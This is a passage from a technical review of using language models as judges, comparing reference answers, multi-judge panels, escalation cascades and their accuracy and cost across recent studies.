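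|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| | No | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

On questions the judges could not answer, human references raised kappa by 0.42 or more. Using the judges' own answers as references on these questions lowered kappa slightly for four judges and did not change it for Phi 4. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) describes the same problem, in which a judge that is confident in its own wrong answer penalises correct answers for differing from it.

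A good reference can also make up for a weaker judge. GPT-4o could answer about 70% of the questions, and Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, could answer about 52%. Weighting the kappas by these shares gives roughly 0.71 for Qwen with human references and 0.65 for GPT-4o with its own answers. The gap was wider when the judges graded one response at a time, with roughly 0.55 for Qwen and 0.40 for GPT-4o. These weighted figures are estimates because kappas do not average exactly.

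A model can write the reference, as long as a person checks it. On questions GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had verified, a difference within the margins of error. Writing and checking each financial question and its answer took about an hour, so verifying a model's answer instead could save a lot of work.

Badshah and Sajjad saw a similar effect on short factual questions. When given a reference answer, models could accurately judge answers to questions they had got wrong.

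### The same three judges with and without a reference

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) compares a vote with a reference most directly. A panel of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B accepted or rejected factual claims. One set had 300 true claims and 300 with a changed number, and another had the same mix with changed names. The judges saw each claim first on its own and then with a trusted passage on the subject. The table gives the majority's verdicts.

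| Claims | Reference | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed numbers | None | 42.7% | 58.1% |
| Changed numbers | Trusted passage | 0% | 100% |
| Changed names | None | 11.9% | 63.9% |
| Changed names | Trusted passage | 0% | 100% |

Without a reference, the panel was right on about 58% of the number claims, barely better than chance. Requiring unanimity did not solve the problem, since all three judges accepted 20% of the false number claims and only 27% of the true ones. Some of these errors were hard to spot, so Zhou and Lin also looked at only the false claims that GPT-4o could detect. Among these, all three judges still accepted 15.9% of the claims with changed numbers, about three times as many as expected if their errors were independent.

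This test is close to a best case for references, because the passage directly contradicts the changed detail and the judge only has to compare two texts. The scientific claims in the SciFact collection are harder to judge. Without a reference, all three judges accepted the same ten of 190 false claims. With a reference, no false claim was accepted by all three. Their errors were still correlated, at 0.25 when the reference was a few key sentences and 0.11 when it was a paper's full abstract.

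Larger judges still needed a reference. A panel of Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemma-2-27B accepted 44 of the 190 false claims by majority and 21 unanimously. When the same judges rechecked the accepted claims against the full abstracts, only two false claims remained.

Poor references had mixed effects. Zhou and Lin used a simple keyword search to find references for the small panel, and it found relevant evidence for at most 44% of the false claims. When the panel rechecked its accepted claims against three retrieved sentences, its acceptance rate fell from 21.1% to 2.1% for false claims and from 59.5% to 32.6% for true claims. Overall accuracy fell from about 69% to 65%, so these references helped only if accepting a false claim is worse than rejecting a true one.

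A good reference can also lead judges to miss errors unrelated to it. The panel accepted about 1% of self-contradictory false claims without a reference and 14% with one. Its overall accuracy still rose, because it accepted all the true claims with a reference and only 55% without one.

### One reference for eleven judges

Shi, Liu and colleagues tested references on a wider range of tasks in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*. Eleven open models picked the better answer in each of 1,385 pairs of chatbot answers from five human-labelled datasets. Giving the models one reference answer from GPT-4o raised their mean accuracy from 73.7% to 79.1%.

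| Judge | No reference | One reference |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61.2% | 69.6% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 63.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8% | 79.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.3% | 77.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| GLM-4-9B | 77.3% | 79.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 80.1% | 84.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.8% | 85.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 83.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6% | 85.9% |

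The weakest judges gained most from references. The paper states that references significantly improved every judge, but Qwen-2.5-14B got slightly worse and Llama-3.1-70B hardly changed. The figures for individual judges average 75.8% without references and 80.0% with them, a gain of 4.2 points rather than the reported 5.4, and the paper does not explain the difference.

Switching to a better judge often improved accuracy more than adding a reference. Llama-3.1-70B without a reference was more accurate than nine of the other ten judges with one.

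Much of the gain depended on the prompt. The team prompted judges to check facts against the reference and to mark down content that went beyond it. When judges used the same references with an earlier study's prompt, which gives little guidance on using them, mean accuracy rose only from 72.3% to 74.0%.

The quality of the reference mattered too. When Llama-3.1-70B was the judge, references from GPT-4o raised its accuracy on four of the datasets from 83.2% to 85.6%, but references from the much weaker Tulu-2-7B raised it only to 83.4%. The paper's text reports a larger gain for Tulu's references because it uses a baseline of 80.3%, which appears to be Llama's score on one of the datasets.

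Strong judges need better references than they can write themselves. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by only 0.8 points, to 87.6%, when it used its own references. On the dataset with deliberately misleading answers, its accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.4% after an expert corrected some of those references. But the expert corrected only 23 references for 319 pairs, all for pairs that GPT-4o had judged wrongly. Its score on those pairs could hardly fall, so the test probably overstates the benefit.

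### Adding more references

Shi, Liu and colleagues also collected reference answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. A judge compared the same two answers once using each reference, and they took its majority verdict. Mean accuracy was 81.4% with one reference, 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five.

The starting figure of 81.4%, which the paper labels "Single Best" without explanation, is higher than the 79.1% in the main test. The label may refer to the best of the five reference writers, while the main test used GPT-4o. If so, choosing a better writer added 2.3 points, and voting over four more references added only 0.9. A different way of averaging could also explain part of the 2.3-point difference. A separate comparison on four of the datasets has a clearer baseline, with one GPT-4o reference giving 78.2% and the vote giving 78.9%.

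Putting three references into one prompt worked less well. On the same four datasets, accuracy was 76.2% with a prompt to choose the answer more similar to the references overall, and 74.8% with a prompt to choose the answer that best matched any one of them. These prompts resemble the mean and maximum rules. Their wording also differed from that of the single-reference prompt, so the extra references may not be the cause of the lower accuracy.

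### When the judge and the reference conflict

*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026), a study covering three languages, found that adding a reference answer reversed as many as 85% of the judges' verdicts in some settings. This is mostly evidence against judging without a reference, because the judges had been accepting too many wrong answers, and on a sample with human labels the changes generally agreed with those labels.

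Judges also sometimes override the reference. In Lee and colleagues' tests with wrong references, judges overrode absurd references far more often than plausible ones. One absurd reference names the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. A plausible wrong reference says Iceland is made up of "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes". The table shows results for five of the 13 judges on science questions.

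| Judge | Accepts an answer that repeats an absurd reference | Accepts an answer that repeats a plausible wrong reference | Rejects the true answer when given a plausible wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 60.5% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.7% | 81.8% | 63.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.3% | 94.1% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 94.4% | 97.2% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 99.8% | 96.4% |

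When the wrong reference was absurd, ten of the 13 judges rejected most answers that matched it. The exceptions were GPT-5 and the reasoning versions of two Qwen3 models. When the wrong reference was plausible, all 13 accepted most answers that matched it, and 11 rejected the true answer most of the time. The team had kept a plausible reference only if every judge considered it wrong when asked directly, so ignorance alone does not explain these verdicts.

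A panel is therefore poor protection against realistic mistakes in a reference. The judges may split over an absurd reference, or most may reject it, but a majority will usually follow one with a plausible mistake. If the evaluator wants judges to follow the reference even when it contradicts what they learned in training, recent reasoning models seem to be the better choice.

Having one judge vote several times does not reliably make it follow the reference either. Absurd references lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the science questions by 48.7 points with the standard prompt and by 34.1 points when the prompt told it to rely only on the reference. The drop was 65.4 points when GPT-4o reasoned step by step and took a majority over several runs. But with plausible references, the same method reduced the drop from 22.0 points to 11.8.

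Other text in the prompt can also mislead several judges at once. An AI agent that books a rental car must fill in details such as the vehicle's ID, and a judge may check each value before the booking goes through. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, tested four judges on such values. When the judges could see the source of the correct value, they scored that value above a wrong one in 92% to nearly 100% of comparisons. When the researchers removed the source and left a wrong value in view, the figure fell to between 40% and 49% for all four judges.

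To fix this, the team had another model read the full history and write down the expected value, without seeing the agent's proposal. With this reference, the judges ranked the correct value higher in 98% to nearly 100% of comparisons. Their dependence on the prompt had misled all four judges before, and it helped them here only because the other model's reference was usually right.

### Why judges with the same reference agree more

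When Shi, Liu and colleagues tested 11 judges, two judges agreed on average on 76.6% of pairs without a reference and on 81.4% with one. The paper attributes the increase to "shared grounding" that reduces variance in the judges' decisions. Higher accuracy would also raise agreement by itself, since two judges that are both right always agree.

The two effects can be separated roughly. With only two possible verdicts, two judges disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If each has accuracy *p* and their errors have correlation *r*, they agree on a share of items equal to

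$$1 - 2p(1-p)(1-r)$$

With *p* = 0.737 and agreement of 76.6%, the correlation is about 0.40. With the reference, accuracy rose to 79.1%, which would have raised agreement to about 80% if the correlation had stayed the same. Agreement was actually 81.4%, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. So about 3.4 points of the 4.8-point rise come from higher accuracy, and the rest from errors that overlap slightly more.

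The balance differs between datasets. On MT-Bench, the implied correlation rises from 0.40 to 0.51, but on the dataset of misleading answers it falls from 0.44 to 0.40.

The extra overlap may come from judges relying on the same flawed references, or from doubtful human labels. If references correct most of the judges' real mistakes, a larger share of the remaining errors will be cases where the label is wrong, and good judges will all "err" on those. Giving each judge a different reference would help tell these explanations apart, because it should reduce only the overlap caused by shared references.

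### References for open-ended tasks

Even a correct reference can mislead judges when many different answers are acceptable. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested how well judges find errors in news summaries. When the judge was shown the original article, a larger share of its complaints pointed to real errors. Adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of that gain. A likely reason is that judges treated harmless differences from the reference as faults.

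Giving the judge a reference summary without the article did not help either. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.552, compared with 0.565 for a judge that saw only the output. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty items that the judge flags and the share of sound items that it does not flag, so 0.5 is chance.) References did help on questions with a single answer.

When judges check whether a text is faithful to its source, it is better to give them the source. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, on a collection of claims with human labels. Their balanced accuracies were 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, so the worst judge with the source did far better than the best judge without it. The study did not test a panel, but these results suggest that missing information limited the judges much more than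 their individual weaknesses did.

### Combining judges and references

No published experiment appears to vary the number of judges and the number of references together, but the results from Shi, Liu and colleagues allow a rough estimate for panels of three. The estimate uses Zhang's formula, given earlier, which calculates the accuracy of a three-judge majority from the judges' average accuracy and error correlation. The single-judge figures below are measured, and the panel figures are estimates.

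| | One average judge | Three judges |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 73.7% | about 76% |
| One shared reference | 79.1% | about 81% |

On these figures, one reference helps more than two extra judges, and using both is better than using either alone. Under the same assumptions, even an unlimited panel without a reference would reach only about 79%, the same as one average judge with a reference. But these are averages over judges of very different quality, and Llama-3.1-70B alone, at 85.6% without a reference, beats both estimated panels. Panels that share the same guidance can also do much worse than their best member. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the median of three judges trailed the most accurate judge by up to 12.8 points.

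Evaluators who combine a reference answer with several judges usually give every judge the same reference. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, has three models from different developers grade each essay against one reference solution and takes the median. The judges also grade three control answers: the reference solution itself, the solution to another case, and a text that only repeats the facts. These controls can expose a judge that ignores the reference, but not an error in the reference, because a judge that follows a flawed reference will still give it a high mark.

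Giving each judge a different reference might protect better against errors for the same number of calls. Suppose every question has one right answer, 5% of references are wrong, and a judge that follows a wrong reference always gives the wrong verdict. Suppose also that each judge independently misreads its reference 5% of the time, which reverses its verdict.

| Arrangement | Judge calls | Accuracy |
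|---|---|---|
| One judge, one reference | 1 | 90.5% |
| Three judges, the same reference | 3 | 94.3% |
| Unlimited judges, the same reference | Unlimited | 95.0% |
| Three judges, each with a different reference | 3 | 97.5% |

More judges remove the misreadings, but judges that share a reference cannot be right on more than 95% of items. Different references remove that limit if they are wrong on different questions. If they are all wrong on the same 5%, as could easily happen with references from similar models, accuracy falls back to 94.3%. Like any vote over references, this arrangement suits only references that should all agree. When they should, a split vote can also help the evaluator find the faulty ones.

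## What extra judge calls cost and what they buy

Three judges, each with a different reference, require three calls per item instead of one. The added cost depends mostly on which models are the judges, because list prices now differ by a factor of 100 within a single company.

### The bill for one evaluation

Companies charge for judge models by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. Tokens in the prompt have one price, and tokens that the model writes, including any reasoning, have a higher one. For *N* items, the cost is

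$$C = N \times R \times S \times O \times \sum_{j=1}^{J} \frac{t_j^{\text{in}}\,p_j^{\text{in}} + t_j^{\text{out}}\,p_j^{\text{out}}}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

Here *R* is the number of references that each get their own prompt, *S* the number of repeats, *O* the number of presentation orders (1 or 2) and *J* the number of judges. Judge *j* reads $t_j^{\text{in}}$ tokens and writes $t_j^{\text{out}}$ tokens per call, at prices $p_j$ in dollars per million tokens. If all the references share a prompt, *R* is 1 and the prompt is longer.

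Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 pairs of answers to judge, with 1,000 tokens in each prompt and 200 in each judge's reply. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, $2 and $10 for GPT-6 Sol, and $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna. One Astra call therefore costs one cent for input and one cent for output. The small panel in the table combines Luna with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash ($0.75 and $3.75) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ($0.15 and $0.60).

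| Arrangement | Calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, once | 10,000 | $2 |
| Small panel, once each | 30,000 | $20 |
| GPT-6 Sol, once | 10,000 | $40 |
| Small panel, both orders, three references in turn | 180,000 | $118 |
| GPT-6 Astra, once | 10,000 | $200 |
| GPT-6 Astra, both orders | 20,000 | $400 |
| GPT-6 Astra, both orders, three references in turn, five runs | 300,000 | $6,000 |

Eighteen calls per pair to small models cost less than one call to the large one.

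The actual cost of judge calls also depends on how much each model writes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch ran Gemini 3.8 Flash and the older GPT-5.6 Luna on the same items. Gemini's prices were three to four times Luna's, but its bill was 11 times as high, partly because it produced far more reasoning.

Evaluators can cut costs without changing the judge. When Rao and Callison-Burch put all the criteria for an output into one request instead of sending one request per criterion, the cost fell by 45% for Luna, 44% for Gemini and 18% for DeepSeek. Repeating the same prompt can also cost less, because OpenAI charges a tenth of the usual input price for text it has recently processed and stored. Five Astra runs on the 10,000 pairs would cost about $665 instead of $1,000 if every repeat used the stored prompt.

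### Waiting time

Each extra judge adds to the cost of an evaluation, but not necessarily to the time it takes. If an evaluator calls all the judges at once, the panel takes as long as its slowest member. In the tests by Rao and Callison-Burch, Luna took 14 minutes to judge all 5,003 items, Gemini took 16 and DeepSeek took 105, so a panel of all three would have taken at least 105 minutes.

Delays are also more common with a panel than with a single judge. If each judge is unusually slow on 5% of calls, independently of the others, three judges running in parallel delay 14% of items and nine delay 37%.

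Judge calls may cost less if the evaluator can wait for the results. OpenAI takes 30% off its token prices for eligible background requests with a two-hour completion window, and 40% off with an eight-hour window. These discounts help when an evaluator grades a benchmark overnight, but not when a judge must approve a chatbot's answer before the user sees it.

### Why the 2024 panel was so cheap

Verga and colleagues reported that their panel was seven to eight times cheaper than GPT-4, based on list prices from early 2024. Calling each of the three panel members once cost a total of $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. This made the panel 8 times cheaper for input and 7.1 times cheaper for output.

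A panel of three costs less than a single judge only if its average member costs less than a third as much. In 2024 the average member cost between a twenty-first and a twenty-fourth as much as GPT-4 Turbo, so the whole panel cost between a seventh and an eighth as much. The table repeats the calculation with prices from autumn 2026. The mid-priced panel consists of GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the prices for the last two come from *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026).

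| Panel | Panel's price, input / output | Single judge | Single judge's price | Saving from the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verga and colleagues, 2024 | $1.25 / $4.25 | GPT-4 Turbo | $10 / $30 | 7 to 8 times cheaper |
| Small panel, 2026 | $1.00 / $4.85 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | About 10 times cheaper |
| Small panel, 2026 | $1.00 / $4.85 | GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | About 2 times cheaper |
| Mid-priced panel, 2026 | $6.00 / $32.00 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | About 1.6 times cheaper |
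| Mid-priced panel, 2026 | $6.00 / $32.00 | GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | None: 3 times dearer |

A panel of smaller judges still costs less than the most expensive single judge, but that judge is rarely the only alternative. These ratios also hold only if every model writes the same amount. On the 5,003 items that Rao and Callison-Burch used, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash together cost $26.61, nearly twice the roughly $15 for GPT-5.6 Terra, a larger and better model, on its own. Gemini accounted for $20.59 of the panel's total.

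### Calling a third judge only after a disagreement

Many of the calls a three-judge panel makes have no effect on its verdicts. In *DAFE*, Badshah and Sajjad (2025) proposed asking two judges and calling a third only if the two disagree. They later renamed the method Consensus via Lightweight Efficient Voting and published it as *CLEV* (2025).

For two-way verdicts, asking a third judge only when the first two disagree gives the same majority verdict as always asking all three. If the first two agree, the third can't change the majority. If they disagree, the third judge's vote decides under both procedures. This holds as long as the third judge doesn't see the other verdicts.

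If the first two judges disagree on a share *d* of items, the average number of calls per item is 2 + *d*. With 15% disagreement, that is 2.15 calls instead of 3, or 28% fewer. The reduction is smaller on hard material, where judges disagree more often. Llama-3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, the first two judges in the study, disagreed on up to 20.3% of answers to TriviaQA questions and up to 44.3% of answers to FreshQA questions, which are about recent events.

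The order of the judges affects the price but not the verdict, so the most expensive judge should usually go last. Suppose the first two judges are GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the third is GPT-6 Astra. Asking all three about each of the 10,000 pairs costs about $205. Calling Astra only when the first two disagree, which happens on 15% of pairs, lowers the total to about $35.

The shortcut also works for scores if the evaluator takes the median, because two equal scores out of three are always the median. It doesn't work for the mean. After two scores of 4, a third score of 1 would leave the median at 4 but lower the mean to 3. Larger panels can also stop as soon as one side has a majority. Five independent judges that are each right 80% of the time need 3.6 calls on average.

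Badshah and Sajjad report surprisingly large gains in accuracy as well. Over 16 combinations of dataset and answering model, the vote's kappa against human labels averaged 0.905, compared with 0.845 for the best single judge in each combination. Some of the results are hard to reconcile with other studies. For one model's FreshQA answers, the three judges scored 0.70, 0.71 and 0.78 on macro-F1, a measure that gives both verdicts equal weight, and the vote scored 0.94. If macro-F1 is close to accuracy here, a vote among judges with independent errors would have scored only about 0.82. To reach 0.94, the judges' errors would have had to overlap less than chance predicts, whereas nearly every other study finds that they overlap more.

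### Escalating doubtful verdicts

A cascade can save more by starting with one judge instead of two. The evaluator accepts the first judge's verdict if its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise calls a stronger judge. If the first judge costs $c_1$ per item, the stronger one costs $c_2$, and the evaluator sends a share *e* of items to the stronger one, the average cost per item is $c_1 + e\,c_2$.

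Both procedures give the same verdict on escalated items, so any difference in accuracy between the cascade and the stronger judge alone comes from the accepted ones:

$$A_{\text{cascade}} - A_{\text{strong}} = (1-e)\,(a_{\text{first}} - a_{\text{strong}})$$

The two terms on the right are the judges' accuracies on the accepted items. If the evaluator accepts 60% of verdicts, and the judges are right on 95% and 96% of those, the cascade is 0.6 points less accurate than the stronger judge alone. The cascade can beat the stronger judge only if the first judge is more accurate on the accepted items.

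Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether that happens with "decision models", which work like classifiers, returning a probability for each permitted answer and writing no text. They tested TypeSafe's Jev in the September 2026 version of the study and added Perplexity's Decider in the October revision. They compared these models with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 pairs of one output and one criterion, drawn from seven benchmarks with human labels.

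Jev judged everything for 6 cents. Across both ways of presenting the criteria, the LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models and took 5 to 350 times as long. Yet each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

The cheap and expensive judges made many of the same mistakes, including confident ones. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of ratings, 84 in all. The three LLM judges gave 252 verdicts on these items, and 96% repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, since the human raters had disagreed on 62 of the 72 Jev errors that had several ratings.

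Shared errors explain why the cascades saved money but gained little accuracy. When Jev is confidently wrong, accepting its verdict doesn't lower accuracy if the stronger judge would have made the same mistake. But shared errors also leave few items where Jev is right and the stronger judge is wrong. With the three LLM judges as fallbacks, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the team chose the threshold on the same items it used for scoring. With Jev first and thresholds tested on separate items, the main cascades trailed the best single judge on six of nine test sets. Still, cascades could match the best LLM judge for less than half its cost on most sets.

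Li, Miao and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in September 2026 with a cascade that used Jev first and GPT-6 Astra as the stronger judge. Jev cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments and GPT-6 Astra cost $12.18. They had Jev judge each pair in both orders and averaged its probabilities. For RewardBench and JudgeBench, they used a small sample to set the confidence threshold at 0.9, then tested it on other pairs. For two new test sets of right and wrong answers, they chose stricter thresholds and ran the cascade live.

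| Test pairs | Jev alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Cost compared with GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| Two new sets (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

The cascade saved most of the money on ordinary preferences but only a quarter on the harder new sets, where Jev was weak. In a live run on 510 of the RewardBench and JudgeBench pairs, it also cut the median wait from 2.10 seconds to 0.27. On the new sets, the median wait barely changed because most pairs needed both judges.

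Both studies found savings but little or no gain in accuracy over the best single judge, so they conflict less than they appear to. Li, Miao and colleagues compared the cascade with GPT-6, which was not always the best judge. Over all 1,500 RewardBench pairs, the cascade reached 93.8%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro alone reached 94.3%. With the more accurate GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, the cascade scored 91.2% over three benchmarks and Sol alone scored 91.1%. The savings were possible on JudgeBench because GPT-6 corrected 60 of the 75 mistakes Jev made when it judged each pair once.

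Choosing the threshold requires labelled items from the same task. Li, Miao and colleagues recommend using about 100 and choosing the most permissive threshold for which even a pessimistic estimate of the loss relative to the stronger judge is within two points. In simulations, the loss exceeded two points about 5% of the time under this rule, compared with 40–50% of the time when the threshold was chosen using the measured loss without a safety margin.

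*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) sets the threshold on a calibration set to guarantee a level of agreement with people, rather than to limit the loss against another model. The reliability of either approach depends on how closely the labelled sample matches the items that follow.

Confidence is also a poor guide to correctness on some tasks. Jev made more high-confidence mistakes when the wrong answer was more elaborately written than the right one. On 200 general chatbot responses without a reference, its confidence was unrelated to whether it was right. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 mini were also close to chance on these responses, so escalating to either would not have helped.

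### Repeats, longer reasoning or a stronger model

Asking one judge repeatedly and taking the majority verdict moves the result towards the verdict that judge usually gives. Suppose a judge always gives the same verdict on 80 of 100 items, and on the other 20 gives its usual verdict four times in five. If the usual verdict is right on 12 of those 20, a single run gets 11.2 of them right on average, a majority of three gets 11.6, and unlimited runs get 12, so repetition can raise accuracy on the 100 items by at most 0.8 percentage points.

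Repeating the same call adds nothing for a judge like Jev, which gave the same verdict on all 96 requests that Li, Miao and colleagues repeated. Reversing the order of the answers is often a better use of a second call, because it can cancel position bias as well as random variation. Reversing the order raised Jev's accuracy by 0.76 points, although the margin of error extended down to zero.

Longer reasoning raises costs even when the number of calls stays the same. When Rao and Callison-Burch set the LLM judges to high effort, costs rose by about 24% for Luna, 41% for DeepSeek and 108% for Gemini. The extra reasoning gave no visible advantage, as the judges were significantly more accurate than Jev in two of 27 comparisons, compared with four at the default settings. Most of those items were ratings of qualities such as how interesting a reply is. Reasoning can matter much more when the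 judge has to work out an answer, as it did for Qwen3-4B on pronoun questions.

A stronger model follows the same pattern. These results from Li, Miao and colleagues are for one call per pair.

| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench | Cost per 1,000 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 92.5% | 78.6% | $0.04 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.1% | 64.0% | $0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.1% | 76.0% | $0.51 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.2% | 88.9% | $4.19 |
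| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9% | 93.1% | $6.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 93.1% | $12.18 |

On RewardBench, GPT-6 cost 277 times as much as Jev and scored no higher. On JudgeBench, where many verdicts depend on checking mathematics, code or logic, GPT-6 scored 14.5 points higher than Jev. GPT-5.6 Sol did at least as well as GPT-6 on both benchmarks for half the price.

### Gains per extra call

The studies use different tasks and starting points, so the following comparison is rough.

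| Change | Extra calls per item | Gain in points | Gain per extra call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best panel of three small judges instead of the best judge (Laddha and colleagues) | 2 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Five references instead of one (Shi, Liu and colleagues) | 4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Five runs of Qwen3-1.7B instead of one | 4 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Jev in both orders instead of one | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Jev's doubtful verdicts to GPT-6, RewardBench | 0.25 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
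| Jev's doubtful verdicts to GPT-6, JudgeBench | 0.65 | 10.9 | 17 |

Calling a much stronger judge on doubtful items brings by far the largest gains but is also the most expensive option. At the average prices above, a second Jev call on every item adds about 4 cents per 1,000 items, while sending a quarter of the items to GPT-6 adds about $3.

Using an existing reference requires no extra judge calls. Adding a 100-token reference to each of 10,000 Astra prompts costs $10, and one model-written reference raised the average accuracy of 11 judges by 5.4 points. Writing references by hand costs much more, but each one can be used to judge every answer to its question. If the 10,000 items are answers from 20 chatbots to 500 questions, the evaluator needs 500 references. These would cost $15,000 at $30 an hour if each took an hour, as for the financial questions that Krumdick and colleagues collected.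 Short factual answers would take far less time.

Human labels are cheaper because the evaluator needs them only for a sample. The annotators who checked feedback on pupils' programs took roughly two and a half minutes per label. At that pace and the same wage, 100 labels take about four hours and cost $120, which is less than the cost of one Astra pass over the 10,000 pairs. If the labels show that GPT-6 Sol is accurate enough, the evaluator saves $160 on this evaluation and on every later one of the same kind and size.
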